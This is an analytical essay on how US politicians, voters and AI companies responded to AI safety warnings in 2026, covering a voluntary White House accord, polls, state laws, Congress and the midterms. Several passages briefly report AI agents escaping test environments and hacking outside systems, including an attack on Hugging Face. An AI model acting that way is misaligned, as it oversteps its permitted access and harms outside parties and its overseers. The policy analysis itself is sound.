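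Trump also argued that regulators would struggle to inspect the models because they are so complex. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", he told reporters. This is an awkward argument for an agreement that depends on outside auditors, because an accountant or a small evaluation firm would have the same trouble as a government inspector. If auditors can inspect the models, the government could hire them.

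Competition with China is probably the argument that matters most to the White House. American rules bind companies that operate in the United States, so if safety work slows them down, a Chinese competitor that skips it may gain ground. How much a company is slowed depends on the rule. Requiring it to hire an auditor would probably delay a model much less than banning the model's release until someone proved it safe. The administration also had other ways to protect the American lead, including the chip rule. It turned down the one approach that might have put both countries under the same restrictions.

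### The case against it

Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This matters most for the auditors, because a company could hire one on terms as narrow as those OpenAI set for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face and still meet the December deadline. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and Mascellino's account of the terms includes no duty to publish them or send them to the government.

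On the day the Accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. The report gave the Accord's critics an example of managers failing to act on a problem that employees had found. Two of the Accord's four layers consist of employees checking things inside the company. The Accord also adds a board committee, which could help, but only if warnings reach it and its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

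Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies can reduce the risks. The race, which Coxon and Amodei both described, is the main reason to doubt voluntary promises. A company is most tempted to break a promise when keeping it would hurt the company most, for example when an auditor finds a fault a week before a major release. A company that delays can't be sure the other five will too, and companies outside the agreement haven't promised anything.

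Earlier voluntary commitments had mixed results. In 2023, the Biden White House got leading AI companies to make eight commitments, including outside testing of their models. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched those commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. For the commitment to secure model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the average was only 17%. Actual compliance was probably somewhat better, since companies may have done things they didn't disclose. The results suggest that such commitments do influence companies, but unevenly, so one company's high score is weak evidence that others comply.

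### Whether the response was symbolic

A strictly symbolic response is an official act that signals concern without changing anyone's legal obligations. By that definition, the Accord and its deadlines are symbolic, but the renaming order is not, because it changes what agencies must write. It also signals enthusiasm more than concern.

The idea goes back to the political scientist Murray Edelman, who used it more broadly. *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) starts from the fact that most people can't follow the details of policy, so they look for signs that someone is dealing with a threat. An organized industry follows the details and bargains over them because its profits depend on them. A government can therefore satisfy both by reassuring the public and giving the industry most of what it wants in practice. Once the public feels reassured, it stops pressing for anything stronger.

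Many of Edelman's examples were laws with real penalties, such as the American antitrust statutes, which he thought had calmed people's fears of big business without restraining it much. By his reasoning, a binding law can be mostly symbolic if nobody enforces it, and a voluntary agreement could be substantial if companies kept it.

The Accord as signed in September fits Edelman's description quite well. The president presented it at a White House ceremony and compared it to a constitution, while the companies kept control over every decision that affects their business. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) makes a similar criticism in its title.

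The December deadlines are harder to dismiss as symbolic. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has "robust internal controls," but on January 1 a reporter can ask six companies who their auditors are, and a company without one will have to explain why. An auditor with good access might also find something the company would rather not know. But hiring an auditor is relatively easy. Stronger evidence that the Accord is more than symbolic would be an auditor publishing what it was allowed to examine, or a company postponing a release because of an audit. Critics should say in advance what evidence they would accept, because otherwise they can call any measure they consider too weak "symbolic."

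### How the public rates the government

Edelman's theory also implies that the public should have calmed down, but there is little sign that it did. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters said the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. AI was still rising on Navigator Research's list of national priorities in early October. Many respondents may not have heard of the Accord by then, in which case it could not have reassured them.

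AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. If four in ten adults are Republicans or lean Republican, at least one in six of that group must have disapproved, because everyone else makes up only 60% of adults.

It's harder to say what these people disapprove of. Some probably want stricter rules for AI companies, and others may be angry about a data center near their home. Many would disapprove of anything this president did. Disapproval of Trump's overall performance in Quinnipiac's September poll was not far below AP-NORC's figure for AI, and the two pollsters use different methods. The Reuters/Ipsos question is more informative because it specifies the direction of the complaint. It also covered both Congress and the administration, so the answers depend less on people's opinion of Trump, although his party controlled both.

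Low ratings also predate the warnings. In March, most people told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The UMass Poll also found that most people thought Trump had handled AI poorly. It came out on the same day as the "hoax" remark, so its respondents can't have been reacting to that remark.

### Whether the polls influenced the White House

In a little over two weeks, the president went from calling the danger a hoax to signing a safety agreement. Polls on AI's dangers came out in those same weeks, and the press offered several explanations for the agreement. The News International linked the Accord to growing concern among voters before the midterms, and Basu presented it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* mentions mounting calls for tighter guardrails.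 All three pressures existed at once, so the timing fits each explanation equally well and doesn't show that the polls changed the president's mind.

No direct evidence that public opinion shaped the White House's response appears to have become public, such as an official citing a poll, a leaked memo about one, or a participant's later account of the decision. The closest evidence is what the heads of companies said. Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine, and Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Both were evidently aware that people distrust the industry, but they don't speak for the government.

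The Accord's content suggests that the incidents shaped it more than the polls did. Mascellino notes that its language about models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways closely matches what Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed in the preceding months. An agreement written to please voters would more likely have mentioned jobs, fraud, children or electricity bills, which worry more people than runaway agents do. The White House may still have wanted some agreement because of voters, and left the details to people who were thinking about the incidents.

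Trump's remarks also don't seem to follow public opinion closely. Politico was conducting its poll when he spoke of a hoax, and most of his own voters in the poll took the risk more seriously than that. The statement against "any form of robust regulation" came about two weeks after the midterms, when pleasing voters mattered less. But the audience was also different, and foreign leaders were considering rules that could affect American companies.

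Polls might have influenced the wording more than the policy. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued that American politicians mostly use polls to find language that will sell what they already want to do. That would fit the autumn of 2026, when Trump began to speak of guardrails while still opposing regulation. But the record would fit equally well if he had never looked at a poll on AI and had just listened to the executives at the table, who wanted to be seen acting on safety and, in most cases, preferred to do it themselves.

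## What lawmakers did and whether voters rewarded it

The White House settled for promises, but three American states and the European Union have passed binding safety rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. These laws are the best evidence that politicians sometimes answer concern about AI with more than announcements. But lawmakers adopted all of them before September 2026, so none can be a response to that month's warnings.

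### The binding rules and their dates

| Law | Adopted | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | 2024 | In stages; the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

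California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who report catastrophic risks. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the news site The Paypers. Illinois will also require annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for any state. The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported.

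A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion in Europe, but only $1 million for a first violation in New York. A company that size would hardly worry about the New York fine, though it might worry about the publicity.

Illinois acted closest in time to the summer's incidents. Its governor signed the bill in July, the month OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the legislature normally finishes its spring session by the end of May, so members almost certainly voted before anyone outside the companies knew of the attack.

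These laws could still be a response to older concerns, because majorities have favored more caution with AI since at least 2023. Governors also softened the laws considerably. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down.

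The strongest official reaction to the incidents may come from the European Commission. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Even a successful investigation wouldn't show that European leaders were following the polls, because regulators are supposed to look into serious incidents whether or not the public is worried.

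### What Congress did

Congress reacted to the warnings with statements, an inquiry and a bill. Common Dreams reported on September 16 that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" on AI and called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. An inquiry can bring out documents a company would rather keep private, and a committee can compel testimony, but neither requires companies to change how they test their models.

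Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

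Polls show limited support for the position of the bill's sponsors. Mousicos reported that in Bryson Gillette's late-September survey of registered voters, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. Neither question mentioned a pause on advanced AI in general. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and regulatory guardrails, only 21% chose the ban.

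By a strict definition, this bill is symbolic too, because a bill that never passes changes nobody's legal duties. But Sanders and Casar were in the minority in September and couldn't have passed it. The president could have asked a Congress run by his own party for a safety law but chose a voluntary agreement instead.

The fight over state laws may matter more than any of these proposals. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would be back to voluntary commitments on most of what the laws require. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress hasn't passed the White House's proposed framework for overriding them. New York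 has meanwhile opened registration for the developers its law covers.

### Poll figures in political argument

Campaigners and commentators quoted polls about AI throughout the autumn. They mostly got the numbers right but often claimed more than the numbers could support.

The headline of the article that reported Van Hollen's demand said 63% of Americans "fear" AI could end humanity, although many of them had only called the risk moderate. His proposal doesn't depend on that figure, because far more than 63% support safety requirements in most polls.

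People who wanted to play the issue down did something similar. Just before the midterms, an NBC News poll found that 3% of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) quotes an X post by Steve Everley that contrasted this result with headlines about a "data center election" and gave the voters' response as "No it's not." The 3% is accurate, but an issue can influence many people's votes without being their top concern.

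Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI regulation, paid for a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Questions like this overstate the effect on elections. Some of those voters would not have supported the candidate anyway, others would still do so, and many will never find out who paid for the advertisements. The question presumably also covers super PACs that share the sponsor's views.

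After the election, the environmental group Climate Power released an exit poll by Hart Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters in the poll. The headline rightly attributes the claim to the group, but readers could easily mistake the figure for a national one or for the Democrats' advantage on AI as a whole.

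Four members of the UMass Poll team wrote in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that voters had approved measures limiting data centers in 40 of 41 instances. But voters approved only 27 such measures and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because opponents of data centers won all 40 votes.

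### Why a large majority may exert little pressure

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or name the country's main problems. A politician who wants to be reelected cares less about how many people hold an opinion than about how many would change their vote over it.

Navigator Research found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. A senator could still lose fewer votes by siding with the 12% if that group were more likely to switch their vote over the issue. Suppose, using invented rates, that 3% of the first group would abandon a senator who opposed regulation and 20% of the second group would abandon one who supported it. The senator would lose about 2% of all voters by opposing regulation (0.66 × 3) and 2.4% by supporting it (0.12 × 20). The same logic is a common explanation for why American gun laws stay looser than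 most people say they want.

But few ordinary voters seem to feel that strongly about keeping AI unregulated. The most committed opponents of regulation are some of the companies and their investors, who have few votes but a lot of money. If hardly anyone on either side chooses candidates based on this issue, politicians have less reason to fear the public and more to listen to donors.

How AI ranked among voters' concerns in 2026 depends on what pollsters asked.

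| Poll (2026) | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, September | How much they care about each of 13 issues | AI came last |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| Navigator Research, October | Five issues for the president and Congress to focus on | 21% AI |
| Exit polls, November | How much data centers mattered to their vote | Over half said they were a major factor or more |
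| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI, the lowest of any option |

Navigator's 21%, triple the December 2025 figure, is the best evidence that the public increasingly wants politicians to deal with AI. AI was level with crime and taxes, which have decided many campaigns, but far behind inflation, jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). An issue that ranks fifth on someone's list is unlikely to decide that person's vote.

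The gap between 1% and "over half" probably comes from how the questions were asked. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, seems to have made voters single out what drove their vote, so they had to choose between AI and issues such as prices and Trump. The exit polls let people rate data centers separately, so a voter could call five different issues a major factor. Many people will also hesitate to say that a subject didn't matter to them when an interviewer brings it up after months of news coverage. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

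Reason argues that rankings understate the issue, because voters mainly dislike data centers for raising electricity prices and may have counted that under the cost of living. A billboard for a Democratic candidate in Minnesota made the same connection: "We need lower prices, not data centers". Some of the anger counted under prices plausibly had to do with AI, but a law on testing models wouldn't give those voters the cheaper electricity they wanted.

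### Which party voters trust on AI

Even voters who care a lot about AI will reward a party only if they think it would handle the issue better than the other party. The results of two September polls seem to conflict on whether voters see such a difference. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* says that Democrats had "a significant advantage on the issue" in a survey of 1,074 likely voters taken on September 16–17 and 20. In the AP-NORC poll a week later, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI and 21% trusted the Republican Party more, Labow reported. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither party to do a good job.

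The two-point Democratic lead in the AP-NORC poll could easily be chance. For a difference between two answers in the same poll, the margin of error is

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With 0.23, 0.21 and 2,140 people this gives 2.8 points. Allowing for weighting, as AP-NORC's stated margin of 2.9 points for the whole poll does, raises it to about 3.8.

The "neither" option probably explains much of the difference between AP-NORC's result and Rasmussen's. If AP-NORC had made the 39% choose a party and they had split 60 to 40 in favor of the Democrats, the Democrats would have led by about 46% to 37%, which a pollster could fairly have called a significant advantage. Both polls would then be right, with Rasmussen's showing which party people lean toward when pressed and AP-NORC's showing that many people have little faith in either.

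Rasmussen's respondents were also likely voters, a group that favored Democrats in general. In the same month, Rasmussen reported that Democrats had widened their midterm lead to eight points and had even moved ahead on national security. A party with a lead like that will be ahead on most issues, including some it has barely mentioned. AI would count as a Democratic issue only if the party's lead on AI were clearly larger than its overall lead.

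The parties had given voters little reason to see a difference between them on AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic), and the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Navigator also found that majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more regulation.

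### The midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They also flipped at least five governorships, in Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada and Ohio, according to *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026). Much of the press attributed these wins partly to the backlash against AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) said that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) notes that the winning Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) saw the influence of data centers in a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

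It is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Garofalo, who works for a group that campaigns against corporate power, also lists high prices and the war in Iran among the reasons to expect a Democratic victory. A candidate who opposed data centers could therefore have won even if voters did not care about the issue.

CBS News reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. This would have happened even if nobody had voted on the issue. In the UMass Poll, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data center. If the two parties had equal numbers of voters and everyone voted for their own party, 59% of the opponents would have voted Democratic (76 out of 128). Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a local data center, and they voted mostly for Republican candidates.

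Newsweek found that most of the defeated Republicans had pro-AI records, including 13 of the 15 who lost in the House. That finding is informative only if we know how many of the winning Republicans had similar records. If 80% of all House Republicans did, we would expect about 12 of any 15 losers to have them by chance. The article also says that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had such records. Two of five is 40%, and the 60% figure seems to include a third senator, Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom the article counts as a major recipient of AI money.

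Graham's defeat was probably the clearest case of AI featuring in a national race. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won, ran ads about "Data Center Darline". But the ads also portrayed Graham as the president's puppet and as indifferent to the cost of living, so voters who disliked Trump or high prices had reasons unrelated to AI to respond to them.

Reason acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for anyone to stand out. Campaigns may also have used the subject more in districts that were already difficult for Democrats. Either way, the results don't show that the issue reliably won votes.

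Local ballot measures are much better evidence of what people wanted, because voters could express a view on data centers without also choosing a party. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 contests, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. The measures that passed included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban in Ohio, although some were nonbinding statements of opposition. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

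Low salience matters less in a vote like this. A person who would never choose a senator based on data centers can still vote against a data center when the question is on the ballot, without compromising on other issues. The 41 places weren't a random sample, though, since such votes tend to happen where there is already a dispute.

The warnings about AI may have had little to do with any of this. In August, before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, the UMass researchers asked opponents of local data centers for their reasons, and 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, such as noise. Brent Buchanan, the head of Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI, which executives' warnings had reinforced, also influenced how people saw the buildings. Both accounts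 may be true, but a vote against a data center because of its noise is weak evidence that the voter wants safer AI models.

Some evidence suggests that politicians noticed the opposition. Mills also quotes Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, who said Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo attributed this to public resistance but had not seen either governor's private polls. Voters reelected Shapiro but not Abbott.

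### What AI money bought

AI companies and their investors took part in the campaign through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate races (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), most of it before November (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

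The AI money in the election came from two networks on opposite sides of the argument about regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million.

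The two networks clashed most directly in June, in a Democratic primary in New York City. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. The industry spent partly to punish lawmakers who push state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

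Bores lost, which could discourage other legislators from writing similar bills. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores, although super PACs spent more supporting him than opposing him. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Both networks were much more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Critics of the industry told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked AI. The networks haven't confirmed this, and there is a simpler motive for spending in safe seats. The winner is almost certain to be in the next Congress, so the money buys goodwill at little risk.

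Backing candidates in safe seats can also make a super PAC's record look impressive. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs went undefeated in safe races, while most of their money in competitive races went to losers. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races that had results the day after the election. The side these groups backed lost nine of them, and $74.7 million of the $103 million they spent on the twelve races went to the losing side. Most of that was probably cryptocurrency money, because Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the whole general election. Its only large expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Graham.

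Most of the Republicans in close races who had support from either network lost, including those backed by Public First's side. That looks more like a bad year for Republicans than a verdict on AI regulation, though Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, but even Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

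Voters who wanted to punish candidates backed by the industry would also have struggled to trace its spending. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained that this illegally hid which consultants and advertisers received the money. The network has called its methods legal. The Federal Election Commission lacked the quorum needed to decide the matter.

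### Why Congress passed no safety law

Only 7% of Americans put AI among their top five issues in December 2025, the month Hochul signed the RAISE Act. California had passed its law a few months earlier. Committed legislators can evidently pass AI rules while most voters are focused on other issues, so low salience, the most obvious explanation for federal inaction, looks incomplete. It better explains why members of Congress who did nothing had so little to fear from voters.

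Lobbying has a similar problem, because the industry also fought state bills and mostly got weaker laws rather than none. In Washington, it failed to get what many companies wanted most, a federal law overriding the states. But companies usually find it easier to block a bill than to pass one, so lobbying could still have helped keep safety rules off the agenda. Nick Penniman, the head of the political reform group Issue One, said in the webinar Mills covered that the industry would "play both sides of the aisle" to avoid real regulation. Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm for each party, which fits that description, although Public First says it wants stricter rules.

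American institutions probably explain more. In California, New York and Illinois, Democrats held both the governorship and the legislature. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2026, but most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president opposed regulation. Newsweek's ratings suggest that the two parties in Congress weren't far apart on AI safety. But Republicans who wanted a law would have had to defy their own party's president over an issue that few of their voters ranked highly, which is probably why they didn't. This explanation overlaps with lobbying, since companies lobby the White House as well as Congress.

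The new Congress will be a better test of these explanations. From January 2027, Democrats can pass a bill through the House and seek 60 votes in the Senate, but they will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. If Trump vetoes a safety bill, the institutional explanation will look stronger. If Democratic leaders never bring one to a vote, low salience and lobbying will be harder to dismiss as explanations.

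The UMass researchers argue that Democrats now have electoral incentives to put AI regulation on their agenda. The incentives are clearest for data centers, which voters explicitly rejected. A law that kept data centers from raising household electricity bills would respond directly to those voters, but it would not stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test.
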